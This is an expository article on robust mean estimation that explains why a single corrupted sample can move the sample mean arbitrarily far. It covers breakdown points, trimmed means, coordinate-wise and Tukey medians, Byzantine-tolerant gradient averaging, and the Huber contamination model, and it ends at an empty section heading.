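# Why one corrupted sample can ruin the mean, and how the Huber and strong contamination models differ

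## Estimating a mean from data that may be corrupted

Robust statistics studies estimation from data that is partly wrong. Its simplest problem is to estimate the mean of a probability distribution when errors or an attacker have altered a fraction of the observations. How accurate the estimate can be depends on the size of that fraction and on what kinds of alteration are possible, which statisticians and computer scientists describe with several different models. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls mean estimation the prototypical question of statistical inference, since more complex procedures such as linear regression and gradient descent (the step-by-step method behind most machine learning) use it as a component.

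### Clean data

An unknown distribution D produces n data points X₁, …, Xₙ, each a list of d numbers. If each point records a patient's height, weight and blood pressure, then d = 3. The points are independent samples if each comes from D and no point influences another. An estimator is a rule that turns the n points into a guess at some property of D, here its mean μ. The obvious estimator is the sample mean, (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n, and the usual measure of error is the straight-line distance between the guess and μ.

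Theorists most often take D to be a normal distribution. In one dimension this is the bell curve N(μ, σ²), whose density at x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). The standard deviation σ sets the width of the curve. About 68% of draws fall within σ of the mean, about 95% fall within 2σ, and only one in roughly 16,000 is more than 4σ away. In d dimensions, a covariance matrix replaces σ² and describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The standard case is N(μ, I), where the covariance is the identity matrix, so the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. When d is large, a typical draw from N(μ, I) is far from μ. Its squared distance from μ is a sum of d terms that average 1, so the distance is about √d. With d = 10,000, nearly every clean point is about 100 units from the mean.

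The error of the sample mean comes from a similar sum. Averaging n independent numbers of variance 1 gives a number of variance 1/n. Each of the d coordinates therefore adds 1/n to the expected squared error, for a total of d/n, so the typical error is about √(d/n). For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 0.1. Kamath states the result in the field's usual form, which is that with probability at least 95%, the error is at most a constant times √(d/n). The data need not be normal, as long as the variance in every direction is at most 1.

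With clean data, no estimator improves on the sample mean by more than a constant factor, because every estimator has error of order √(d/n) for some value of μ. Learning a normal mean to within a distance α therefore takes about d/α² samples, the form used in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023). Halving the error takes four times the data.

### Where corruption comes from

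All of this assumes that the n points come from D. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gave several reasons why they seldom do. Instruments and clerks round numbers. People make gross errors: they misplace a decimal point, copy a figure wrongly, or accidentally measure a member of a different population. And the model may have been an approximation from the start. Hampel also collected error rates. One check of seismogram readings found that 5% were certain gross errors and another 2% were suspected ones, and a spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12%. Hampel concluded that 5–10% of wrong values in a dataset was "the rule rather than the exception". These figures are old and come from data recorded largely by hand, but they explain why the theory concentrates on corruption of a few per cent of the data rather than one point in a million.

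More recently, people have also begun to corrupt data deliberately. In a data poisoning attack, someone plants fake examples in a machine-learning system's training data. A single bad point can move the sample mean any distance, whether it was planted or accidental.

### The problem as a game

To study corrupted data mathematically, we must specify what the clean data look like, what we want to estimate, and how the data may be corrupted. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* and the University of Washington lecture notes *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) both start with these questions.

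An assumption about the clean data is unavoidable. Without one, an extreme value might be a corruption or might be a perfectly good observation that happens to lie far out, and nothing in the data could decide between them. Hampel's example was income. A few genuine incomes are enormous, and they contribute heavily to the true average, so a method that discounts extreme values would discount just what the analyst needs to count. A stronger assumption buys a smaller error. In one dimension, if 1% of the data are corrupt and the clean data are normal, the Washington notes show that the median errs by something of the order of 0.01σ, given enough samples. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ², the guarantee that the notes prove, for an average that leaves out the extreme values at both ends, is of the order of 0.1σ. (In general the two errors scale as ε and √ε, where ε is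 the corrupted fraction.)

The target is the mean of D, not the mean of the process that produced the corrupted data. Hampel thought that confusing the two was the main fallacy in a common defence of the sample mean, which cites classical theorems showing that the sample mean is optimal even without normality. Those theorems concern the expected value of the observations, "however wrong they be", and an analyst rarely wants an expected value that includes the effect of typing errors.

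The theory assumes that an adversary corrupts the data. An inlier is a data point that came from D, and an outlier is a point that the adversary put there. Because these terms describe where a point came from, an outlier may lie in the middle of the data, and an inlier may by chance lie far from everything else. The contamination fraction ε is the share of the data, or of the probability, that the adversary may corrupt. It has to be below one half. Otherwise the adversary can add a fake dataset as large as the real one, centred somewhere else, and no estimator can tell which half is real. Theorists usually assume that ε is given to the algorithm. According to Kamath, this assumption rarely matters much, with exceptions such as when the covariance is also unknown.

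The analyst first fixes an algorithm. The adversary then chooses a corruption within the rules, and the algorithm receives the resulting data. The analyst wins if the estimate is close to μ with high probability, whatever the adversary chose. The analyst knows only the family to which D belongs, but in every model the adversary knows both D and the algorithm. Canonne and colleagues explicitly give the adversary this knowledge even when it must act before seeing any data. The same assumption follows from the form of the guarantee, because a theorem that holds for every D in the family and every permitted corruption also covers the corruption that an adversary who knows D and the algorithm would pick.

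Contamination models differ in whether the adversary can see the sample, add points to it, or remove points from it. In a postal survey, an adversary who can add points slips forged questionnaires into the pile, and one who can remove points throws away genuine ones. An adversary who can do both can replace a genuine questionnaire with a forgery. An adaptive adversary reads the returned questionnaires before deciding what to forge or discard, whereas an oblivious adversary must choose a plan before any are returned. The oblivious adversary still knows the population and how the analyst will process the answers, but doesn't know which answers the sample will contain.

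These powers combine freely, so the literature contains many models. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, classify them in much this way, by the types of corruption an adversary can make and by what the adversary knows about the sample. They also note that many algorithms have proven guarantees under only some of these models. A practitioner who picks an algorithm is therefore also making an assumption about the adversary, perhaps without realizing it.

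### Why assume the worst

It is strange to model accidental errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, as the work of an adversary who knows everything about the problem and wants the analyst to fail. Milder assumptions make the problem much easier where they hold.

Suppose each point has a known probability ε of being drawn from a known error distribution with mean m. The observed data then have mean (1 − ε)μ + εm, so the analyst can estimate μ by subtracting εm from the sample mean and dividing by 1 − ε. This estimate converges to μ as n grows. Or suppose every observation carries random noise that averages to zero, as in the "white noise" model. The sample mean still centres on μ but needs more data to reach the same accuracy. In both cases, the error process is part of the statistical model.

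Another mild assumption is that the errors are small. If corruption moves every point, but none by more than a distance δ, the sample mean moves by at most δ. The question becomes one of numerical stability, which this bound largely settles for the sample mean.

We have no probability distribution for gross errors such as a clerk's misplaced decimal point, which can multiply a value by ten. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) similarly objects that the known guarantees for algorithms that fit a statistical model to data mostly require either that the data come exactly from the model or that the noise be of a known type, typically normal. Worst-case analysis is attractive because it doesn't require such knowledge. An algorithm that withstands every possible corruption of an ε fraction of the data also withstands accidental errors in that fraction, so its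 guarantee is useful even when there is no real adversary.

*Introduction to Robust Statistics* acknowledges that assuming worst-case corruption may be somewhat more pessimistic than necessary. When errors are random and come from a known source, the estimation error goes to zero as the sample grows, but when an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of normally distributed data, an error of order ε remains however many samples the analyst collects, because the number of corrupted samples grows with the sample size. An analyst who knows how the errors arise should therefore use that knowledge, while the worst-case model suits one who doesn't know and prefers a weaker guarantee to one that depends on a guess.

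### Origins

Statisticians trimmed and discarded suspicious values long before there was a theory for doing so. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits John Tukey with apparently being the first to recognise, in a 1960 paper, how badly some standard procedures react to seemingly negligible departures from their assumptions. Tukey compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation. For exactly normal data the standard deviation is better, as precise with 88 observations as the mean absolute deviation is with 100. Tukey then let a small fraction of the points come from a normal distribution three times as wide. Hampel reports, with a correction by Huber, that a fraction of 0.0018 is enough to make the mean absolute deviation better, even though most of these wider-distribution points are too mild to notice.

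In 1964 Peter Huber developed a theory of estimation from corrupted data. *The main contributions of robust statistics to statistical science* (Ronchetti, 2020) describes it as a game between Nature and the Statistician. Nature picks a distribution in the neighbourhood of the assumed one, the Statistician picks an estimator, and the score is the estimator's variance in large samples. For the normal distribution, the Statistician's best choice is a compromise between the mean and the median. It treats points near the centre as the mean does, but limits the influence of points further out.

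Over the following decades statisticians worked out most of what is possible in principle, but they could not compute the estimates in high dimensions. Huber remarked that the effort of computing the estimators then known grew exponentially with the dimension d, so that they "break down by failing to give a timely answer". Faster methods existed, but their error grew with the dimension, typically like ε√d. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 was either too slow or had an error that grew in this way. That year, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) and independent work by Lai and colleagues gave algorithms that nearly avoid this growth in error and run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. For normal data with identity covariance, the error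 due to corruption is of order ε√log(1/ε) for the first algorithm, which does not depend on d, and ε√log d for the second. With 1% corruption in 10,000 dimensions, and ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.02 and 0.03, while ε√d is 1. In 1997 Huber had doubted that the robust regression methods of the day could cope in practice with a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. The program of Lai and colleagues, which estimates a mean rather than a regression, handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions on a laptop in a couple of seconds.

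## How one corrupted point moves the sample mean

The sample mean gives every data point the same weight, 1/n, wherever the point lies. An error in one value therefore shifts the mean by the error divided by n, however large the error is.

### The size of the shift

Suppose an attacker replaces the value x with x′ and leaves the other n − 1 points alone. The sum changes by x′ − x, so the mean moves by

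(x′ − x)/n.

To move the mean of n samples by Δ, the attacker replaces one sample x with x′ = x + nΔ. With n = 1,000 and Δ = 5, that means adding 5,000 to one value. The formula is the same in d dimensions, where x, x′ and Δ are vectors, so the attacker chooses the direction of the error as well as its size.

An attacker who can only add points can also move the mean by any amount. If the n clean points have mean m and the attacker adds a point y, the new mean is (nm + y)/(n + 1), which differs from m by (y − m)/(n + 1). To shift the mean by Δ, the attacker sets y = m + (n + 1)Δ. In the same example, the added point must lie 5,005 above m.

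Collecting more data does not protect the mean from an attacker. Going from a thousand points to a million cuts the ordinary sampling error by a factor of about 32, but the attacker can cancel the extra dilution by making the corrupted value a thousand times larger. Accidents are a little different. A clerk who misplaces a decimal point multiplies a value by ten whatever the size of the dataset, so one such slip matters less as n grows. But the number of slips usually grows too. If the clerk does this to a random 1% of a list of positive numbers, the mean comes out about 9% too high, however long the list is.

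### What the attacker has to know

Ruining the mean takes no sight of the data. Any sufficiently large number will do. Moving the mean to an exact target T takes more, since the attacker who controls the last point must set it to

xₙ = nT − (x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁),

and so has to know the sum of the other points, though not the points themselves.

An attacker who knows the clean distribution D but has not seen the sample can still move the sample mean close to the target T. The attacker chooses the corrupted point using the expected sum of the other points, (n − 1)μ, in place of their true sum. The sample mean then misses T by about σ/√n, which is also the typical error of the clean sample mean as an estimate of μ. With 10,000 points and σ = 1, that is about 0.01. Seeing the sample would therefore make this attack more precise, with almost no additional damage.

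Perhaps equal weights are the trouble, and some other weighted average would be safer. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, ruled this out. They studied machine learning spread over many computers, in which each "worker" uses its share of the data to compute a gradient, a vector that indicates how to adjust the model, and a central server combines the gradients, normally by averaging them. A worker is Byzantine if it may send anything at all. Let the server use any rule of the form

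F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ,

where V₁, …, Vₙ are the workers' vectors and the weights λ₁, …, λₙ are fixed and non-zero. The lemma is that one Byzantine worker can make F equal to any vector U. The proof is a single line: the worker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ,

and substituting this into the rule gives F = U. A small weight is no protection, because the worker divides by it. The server could set the bad worker's weight to zero, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, it would first have to know which worker is bad. It follows that a robust estimator cannot be a weighted average with weights chosen in advance. The influence of a point has to depend on where it lies relative to the others.

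The lemma assumes that the attacker knows the vectors of all the other workers. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, distinguish between attacks that need this knowledge and attacks that don't. In their "omniscient" attack, the attackers add up everyone's gradients, multiply the sum by a large negative number and send the result, so the model takes a long step in the wrong direction. In their "Gaussian" attack, which needs no such knowledge, the attackers send random vectors. When 6 of 20 workers did this in an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate, averaging failed because the average of the 20 vectors then contained random noise with a standard deviation of about 24 in each coordinate.

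### Breakdown point and maximum bias

Statisticians measure this fragility with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit the concept to Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis, while Zuo (2020), in *Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median*, traces its first appearance to a 1967 paper by Joseph Hodges. David Donoho and Peter Huber introduced the finite-sample versions in 1983.

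Donoho and Huber defined the breakdown point in two ways, which Zuo restates. Both definitions start with a clean sample X of n points and an estimator T. In the replacement version, an attacker replaces m of the points with arbitrary values, and the breakdown point is m/n for the smallest m that lets the attacker move the estimate arbitrarily far from T(X). In the addition version, the attacker adds m arbitrary points instead, and the breakdown point is m/(n + m) for the smallest such m, which is the share of bad points in the enlarged sample.

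For the sample mean, m = 1 in both cases, so the breakdown points are 1/n and 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible values.

The median tolerates far more corruption than the mean. Suppose the attacker replaces 499 of 1,000 values with enormous numbers. When we sort the data, the 501 genuine values come first, so the median, the average of the 500th and 501st values, is still computed from two genuine values. It may move, but it stays within the range of the clean data. If the attacker replaces one more value, the 501st value becomes enormous, and so does the median. In general, the replacement version of the median's breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the addition version is exactly 1/2.

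Definitions of the breakdown point vary slightly. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines it as the largest fraction of points that can be corrupted while the error stays bounded, which is 0 for the mean and 499/1,000 for the median in this example.

One half is also the highest breakdown point that any translation-equivariant estimator can have. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding a constant b to every data point changes the estimate by b, as it does for the mean and the median. Suppose one attacker adds to X a copy of X shifted up by b, and another adds a copy shifted down by b. The first corrupted dataset is the second shifted up by b, so the two estimates differ by b. At least one of them is therefore b/2 or more away from T(X), and b can be as large as we like. Zuo uses this construction to put an upper bound on the breakdown point in regression. For estimating a mean,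 it shows that adding n points to n clean ones is always enough to break down the estimate.

Without the condition of equivariance, a useless estimator could have a high breakdown point. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1. Estimators less extreme than the median can also reach 1/2. According to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), Huber showed in 1984 that this holds for a broad class of estimators in which the pull of a distant point levels off without falling back towards zero. Huber's compromise between the mean and the median works this way. Researchers still use the breakdown point to assess new kinds of average. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) proposes an average for data points that are themselves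 probability distributions, and proves that its finite-sample breakdown point is essentially 1/2.

A second pair of definitions describes what happens with unlimited data, using a probability distribution in place of the sample. The estimator is now a function T that maps a distribution p to a number or a vector. The maximum bias of T at contamination fraction ε is the largest possible distance between T(p) and T(p̃), where p̃ is any distribution the adversary can make by corrupting a fraction ε of p. The population breakdown point is the smallest ε at which the maximum bias is infinite.

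The mean has a population breakdown point of 0. For any ε > 0, an adversary who moves a fraction ε of the probability by a distance R shifts the mean by εR, and R has no limit. This agrees with the finite-sample breakdown point of 1/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. The median of a continuous one-dimensional distribution has a breakdown point of 1/2. The maximum bias also gives the size of the error before breakdown. For the median of normal data, this error is of order εσ when ε is small and grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2, but very slowly. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives the rate as the square root of log(1/(½ − ε)).

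### When one point does little harm

The one-point attack works only if the values are unbounded. If every value must lie between a and b, replacing one point moves the mean by at most (b − a)/n, and replacing a fraction ε of the points moves it by at most ε(b − a). In a survey of 1,000 people with yes-or-no answers, one forged questionnaire changes the proportion of yes answers by at most 0.001. The mean of bounded data cannot break down in the sense just defined, because its error cannot be infinite.

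Many real quantities have natural limits of this kind, and a program can reject impossible values, such as an age of 900, without losing genuine data. But the wider the accepted range, the further one false entry can move the mean. If an analyst of incomes accepts anything up to a billion dollars, one false entry among 1,000 can move the mean by a million dollars, and a lower ceiling would exclude genuine incomes.

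An attacker who can only remove points has much less power than one who can add them. Removing a value x from a sample of n points with mean m moves the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1), so a large shift requires a point already far from the mean. In a clean sample of 1,000 normal values, the most extreme one usually lies within 4σ of the mean. Removing a point at that distance moves the mean by 0.004σ, about an eighth of the ordinary sampling error. This is why *Introduction to Robust Statistics* concentrates on models where the adversary can add points.

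Real data sometimes contain such a point. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the small sets of observations whose removal would most change the results of published economic studies. They could not feasibly test every subset, since even choosing 4 observations out of 400 gives over a billion subsets, which would take more than 33 years at one second each. Instead, they computed how fast the estimate changes as the weight of each observation falls, removed the observations with the largest effect, and reran the analysis to confirm the change.

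One of the studies was a randomised trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) covering 16,561 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on business profit was the sample mean for households with greater access to loans minus the sample mean for the control group. This estimate was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for local prices), with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed it to 0.40, with a standard error of 3.19. Removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, changed it to 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain.

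The change of sign matters less than it seems to, because neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The standard errors are more informative, and squaring them shows that a single household accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance of the result. If the two groups were about equal in size, that household's profit over two weeks must have been about 41,000 dollars away from its group's average. The case fits the rule that removing data does great harm only when the data already contain an extreme value, and it shows that a large trial can contain one.

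Removing more than a few points can shift the mean enough to matter even when no value is extreme. Broderick and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, dropping a fraction α of the data moves the mean by at most √(α(1 − α)) times the sample's standard deviation. For α = 1% that is about 0.1 standard deviations, and for normal data the figure is only 0.027. These shifts are small, but many effects that economists study are also small compared with the differences between individuals. In a study of the Oregon Medicaid lottery, which gave some low-income adults the chance to enrol in public health insurance, most of the health benefits were highly statistically significant, yet removing about 0.5% of the respondents was enough to reverse the sign for most of them. Deleting the largest values beforehand does not always help. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, economists had already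 dropped households with very high consumption, but removing three more households still made the effect on non-poor families statistically insignificant.

### Discarding distant points

An analyst can easily spot a value of 5,000 among values near 0, throw it out, and average the rest.

In one dimension, discarding distant points largely works if the analyst is careful about what counts as distant. A common rule is to discard every value more than three standard deviations from the mean, but the outliers affect both the mean and the standard deviation that the rule uses. Suppose an attacker puts a fraction ε of the data at one very remote value R, while the clean values are close to 0 by comparison. The mean is then about εR and the standard deviation about R√(ε(1 − ε)). The outliers are about (1 − ε)R from the mean, or √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. When ε is 10%, they are 3 standard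 deviations away, so the rule keeps every outlier. Hampel estimated ordinary error rates at 5–10%, so this fraction is realistic, although accidental errors would rarely all fall in one place.

The trimmed mean avoids the problem by sorting the data, discarding a fixed fraction at each end and averaging the rest. The University of Washington lecture notes, *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, analyse a version that discards a fraction 2ε at each end, assuming only that D has variance at most σ².

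Only a fraction ε of the points are outliers, so whatever the adversary does, the trimming also removes at least the top ε and the bottom ε of the inliers. A distribution with variance σ² has very little probability further than a few times σ/√ε from its mean, so every point that survives, whether inlier or outlier, is within a constant times σ/√ε of μ. At most εn outliers survive, each with a weight of about 1/n, so together they can move the average by at most a constant times ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. The trimming also removes some inliers, but a small fraction ε of a distribution with standard deviation σ can contribute no more than σ√ε to its mean, so removing them changes the average by an amount of the same order.

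For normal data, the points left after trimming lie much closer to μ, and the error falls to order εσ√log(1/ε). For example, an analyst might have 1,000 normal values, 10 of them corrupt, and cut 20 from each end. If the attacker puts the ten corrupt values at infinity, trimming removes them all, but it also removes ten more good values from the bottom than from the top. The attacker could instead put them just inside the upper cut, about 2σ above μ, where trimming doesn't remove them. Either attack shifts the trimmed mean by about 0.02σ.

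Trimming 20 values at each end gives a breakdown point of 21/1,000, since a 21st enormous value would not be trimmed. Heavier trimming raises the breakdown point, and trimming almost everything leaves the median. But the median of a skewed distribution is not its mean. Exponential waiting times with mean 1 have a median of 0.69, and more clean data will not reduce the difference. Light trimming causes less bias here, but the analyst needs some idea of ε to know how much to trim.

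Vectors in many dimensions have no natural order to trim by. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat a rule that selects the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. The first worker sends a vector remote enough to pull the average of all the vectors far from the good ones, and the second sends that average. The server selects the second worker's vector because the average is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances. Their own rule, Krum, prevents remote vectors from having this effect by adding up only the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbours. But its guarantee requires the true gradient to be longer than a quantity proportional to √d, so Krum becomes harder to rely on as the dimension d grows.

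Rejecting apparent outliers and averaging the rest can also break down under little corruption in high dimensions. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various estimators of this kind have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, about 100 bad points in a million can be enough to move such an estimate arbitrarily far.

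### Outliers of ordinary length

A simpler attack works even when the clean distribution is N(μ, I) and the analyst knows the covariance. With d = 10,000, clean points lie about √d = 100 from μ, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. If an attacker places outliers at a distance of exactly 100, no filter based on distance from μ can remove them without also removing half of the clean data, even if the analyst knows every point's exact distance.

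One such point is harmless to the mean. In a sample of n = 1,000,000 it shifts the estimate by about 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001 (though one ordinary-looking point can be enough to fool certain statistical tests). But suppose that the attacker controls a fraction ε = 0.01 of the sample, which is 10,000 points, and places them all in the same direction from μ. The mean then moves by

ε√d = 0.01 × 100 = 1.

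Without corruption, the error of the sample mean is √(d/n) = 0.1. The attack makes this error about ten times larger using only points of ordinary length.

The planted points shift the sample mean more than the clean ones because they all lie in the same direction from μ. Clean points lie in all directions, so their deviations largely cancel. The deviations of 10,000 clean points add up to a vector of length about 10,000, whereas those of 10,000 planted points add up to one of length 1,000,000.

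Checking each coordinate separately doesn't help either. The attacker can place every planted point at μ + (1, 1, …, 1), which is at distance √d from μ but only one standard deviation above average in each coordinate. Nearly a sixth of the clean values are higher than that in any given coordinate, so a trimmed mean that cuts off 2% at each end of every coordinate keeps all the planted points. Ten thousand identical points would look suspicious, so the attacker can instead draw each coordinate of each planted point from a normal distribution with mean half a unit above the true one and variance 3/4. No two points then coincide, their typical distance from μ is still 100, and the mean moves by 0.5 instead of 1.

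Combining the coordinates reveals the attack. Along the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1), the identical planted points are 100 standard deviations from the centre. An analyst who looked in that direction would see them at once, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose the signs of the diagonal alone. The fast algorithms of 2016 avoid trying every direction by looking for those in which the data vary too much.

### Two medians in many dimensions

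The median works well in one dimension and can be extended to many dimensions in several ways. These extensions differ greatly in how much error they allow.

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate. Computing it takes, on average, about as much work as computing the mean. It copes well with attacks that use extreme values. In one experiment by Xie and colleagues, 6 of 20 workers sent random vectors, and training with this median was only slightly slower than with the best methods. It also tolerates bad values scattered over different rows, as long as they make up less than half of each column. Typing errors often look like this, since a clerk who gets a patient's weight wrong may still get the height right.

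The weakness of the coordinate-wise median is that small errors accumulate across coordinates. For normal data, the adversary can shift the median of each coordinate by an amount of order ε. Shifting all d coordinates at once gives a total error of order √(d × ε²) = ε√d. Planting points at μ + (1, 1, …, 1) does this, because a planted value on the far side of the median has the same effect at any distance. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the error is again about 1. Unlike the mean's error, however, this error stays of order ε√d no matter how far away the planted points are. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives the same order for the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

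John Tukey's median uses all directions at once. The Tukey depth of a point y is the smallest fraction of the data on either side of any plane through y. Points at the edge of the data have a depth near 0, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median.

With normal data, the error of the Tukey median is of order ε in any dimension. Suppose the sample is so large that sampling error is negligible. The true mean μ has a depth of 1/2 in the clean distribution. Corrupting a fraction ε of the data changes the share on either side of any cut by at most ε, so μ still has a depth of at least 1/2 − ε, and the Tukey median is at least as deep. Now take a point at a small distance r from μ, and cut through it at right angles to the line joining it to μ. The share of clean data on the side away from μ is about 1/2 − 0.4r, and corruption can raise this to at most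 1/2 − 0.4r + ε. If the point is the Tukey median, this share must be at least 1/2 − ε, so r can be at most about 5ε. With ε = 0.01, the error is at most about 0.05, even in 10,000 dimensions.

The guarantee requires the shares on both sides of every cut to be accurate to within ε, which takes a sample size of order d/ε², here 100 million. With only a million points, the sampling error is of order 0.1, larger than the effect of the corruption. Finding the Tukey median of an arbitrary set of points is also NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP. A related estimator in *Introduction to Robust Statistics* takes a one-dimensional median in each of a finite set of directions and looks for a point consistent with all of those medians, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

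Ranking these two medians by breakdown point puts them in the wrong order. The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of 1/2 in any dimension, which is the highest possible. Donoho and Gasko showed that the Tukey median has a breakdown point of at least 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions, and that it can be as high as 1/3 if the data are symmetric.

The Tukey median breaks down at 1/3 when the adversary can only add points. Suppose the adversary adds a fraction ε of outliers, all at one remote point. That point has depth ε, because every cut through it leaves all the outliers at or beyond the cut. In two or more dimensions, any other point has depth at most (1 − ε)/2, because some cut through it puts all the outliers on one side and about half of the clean data on the other. Once ε exceeds 1/3, it is larger than (1 − ε)/2, so the remote point is the deepest. An adversary who can also remove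 clean points can take a fraction ε from the side away from the outliers. This lowers the centre's depth to 1/2 − ε, so the Tukey median breaks down at 1/4.

For normal data with identity covariance, in two or more dimensions and with outliers only added, the comparison is as follows.

| Estimator | Population breakdown point | Error due to a small fraction ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0 | Unlimited | Fast |
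| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | Order ε√d | Fast |
| Tukey median | 1/3 | Order ε | NP-hard in general |

The breakdown point misranks the two medians because it depends only on when the error becomes infinite. An estimator that is off by 1 can have the same breakdown point as one that is off by 0.05. Loh calls it "a very rough notion" and notes that it does not depend on the distribution of the data. For the error rates of a few per cent that motivate most of the theory, the maximum bias is a more useful guide, and the Tukey median's is smaller by a factor that grows like √d. The order reverses only when outliers may make up more than a third of the data, because the Tukey median can then be arbitrarily far from the truth while the coordinate-wise median remains a finite distance away.

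## Huber contamination: outliers added without sight of the data

The standard model of added outliers comes from Peter Huber's 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a distribution. The model gives the adversary little power, because the adversary must decide what the bad points will look like before anyone collects the data and cannot choose which good points they replace.

### The model and its density condition

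The adversary chooses an error distribution E, which may be anything at all. Each data point is then an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)D + εE.

Each point comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from the outlier distribution E with probability ε, and the analyst never learns which. In a postal survey with ε = 5%, each envelope independently has a 5% chance of containing a forgery, and the forger decided how to write forgeries before any questionnaires came back.

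An equivalent definition leaves E out. Let p be the density of D and p′ the density of the observed data. The data follow Huber's model exactly when

p′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)p(x) for every x.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives both the mixture and the inequality. The mixture satisfies the inequality because εE can only add to (1 − ε)D. Conversely, if the inequality holds, p′ − (1 − ε)p is never negative and has total mass ε, so dividing it by ε gives the density of a suitable E.

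The inequality lets the adversary add probability anywhere, but no region can lose more than a fraction ε of what it had. If D is a fair coin and ε is 10%, the observed probability of heads can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. If D is normal, no choice of E can remove all the probability between 0 and 1. The inequality becomes easier to satisfy as ε grows, so ε is only an upper limit on the contamination, and an adversary who chooses E = D leaves the distribution unchanged.

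As in every model, the adversary knows both D and the algorithm when picking E. Chance does the rest. Because chance alone decides which points are bad, it thins the inliers at random. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, express this as a conditional statement: given which points are outliers, the others are still independent draws from D. A sample of 1,000 points with 5% contamination therefore contains about 950 points that would make a perfectly good clean sample, if only the analyst could pick them out. (If chance still picks the bad points but the adversary sees the data before filling them in, the model is the malicious noise of learning theory.)

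Independence also helps when an analyst uses one part of the data to set up a procedure and another part to run it. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), which concerns programs that learn by trial and error, estimates a mean this way. It uses half of the data to set a lower and an upper cutoff. In the other half, it replaces any value beyond a cutoff with that cutoff, then takes the average. Because the halves are independent, the outliers in the second half are independent of the errors in the cutoffs.

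### A random number of outliers

In this model ε is a probability, so the number of outliers varies from sample to sample. It has a binomial distribution with mean εn and standard deviation √(nε(1 − ε)). With n = 100 and ε = 5%, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. More than five outliers appear in 38% of samples, and ten or more appear in about 3%.

Because the number of outliers is random, an analyst who reads "5% contamination" as "five bad points" in a sample of 100, and computes a trimmed mean by cutting five values from each end, will leave in an outlier whenever the sample contains six enormous ones. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning* modifies an older trimmed mean to allow for this randomness.

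The fluctuations matter less in larger samples. With 10,000 points, the average number of outliers is 500 and the standard deviation is only 22. In general, the chance of more than 2εn outliers is at most e^(−εn/3), which for this sample is about 10⁻⁷². Bateni and Dalalyan use this bound to show that a guarantee for a fixed number of outliers carries over to Huber's model if that number is twice the expected one and the possible error is bounded.

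Under Huber contamination, every point is an outlier with probability εⁿ, and the data then contain no information about μ. For n = 100 and ε = 5%, this probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰. If μ can be any number, the error in this case has no upper limit, so even a probability of 10⁻¹³⁰ leaves the worst-case expected error unbounded. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that this holds for every estimator, including the median. This is one reason theorists guarantee a small error with high probability rather than a small expected error.

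When estimating a mean, assuming somewhat too much contamination usually does little harm, because doubling a small ε roughly doubles the error that a good estimator allows. Deciding which of two known distributions produced the data can be far more sensitive to ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions, each with only three possible outcomes, for which a tiny relative increase in ε greatly increases the number of samples needed. For some pairs, if the analyst sets ε slightly too low, the standard robust test becomes no better than guessing as the sample grows, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1. These examples are specially chosen, but they show that a rough estimate of ε, such as "about 5%", is not always precise enough.

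### The mean fails even here

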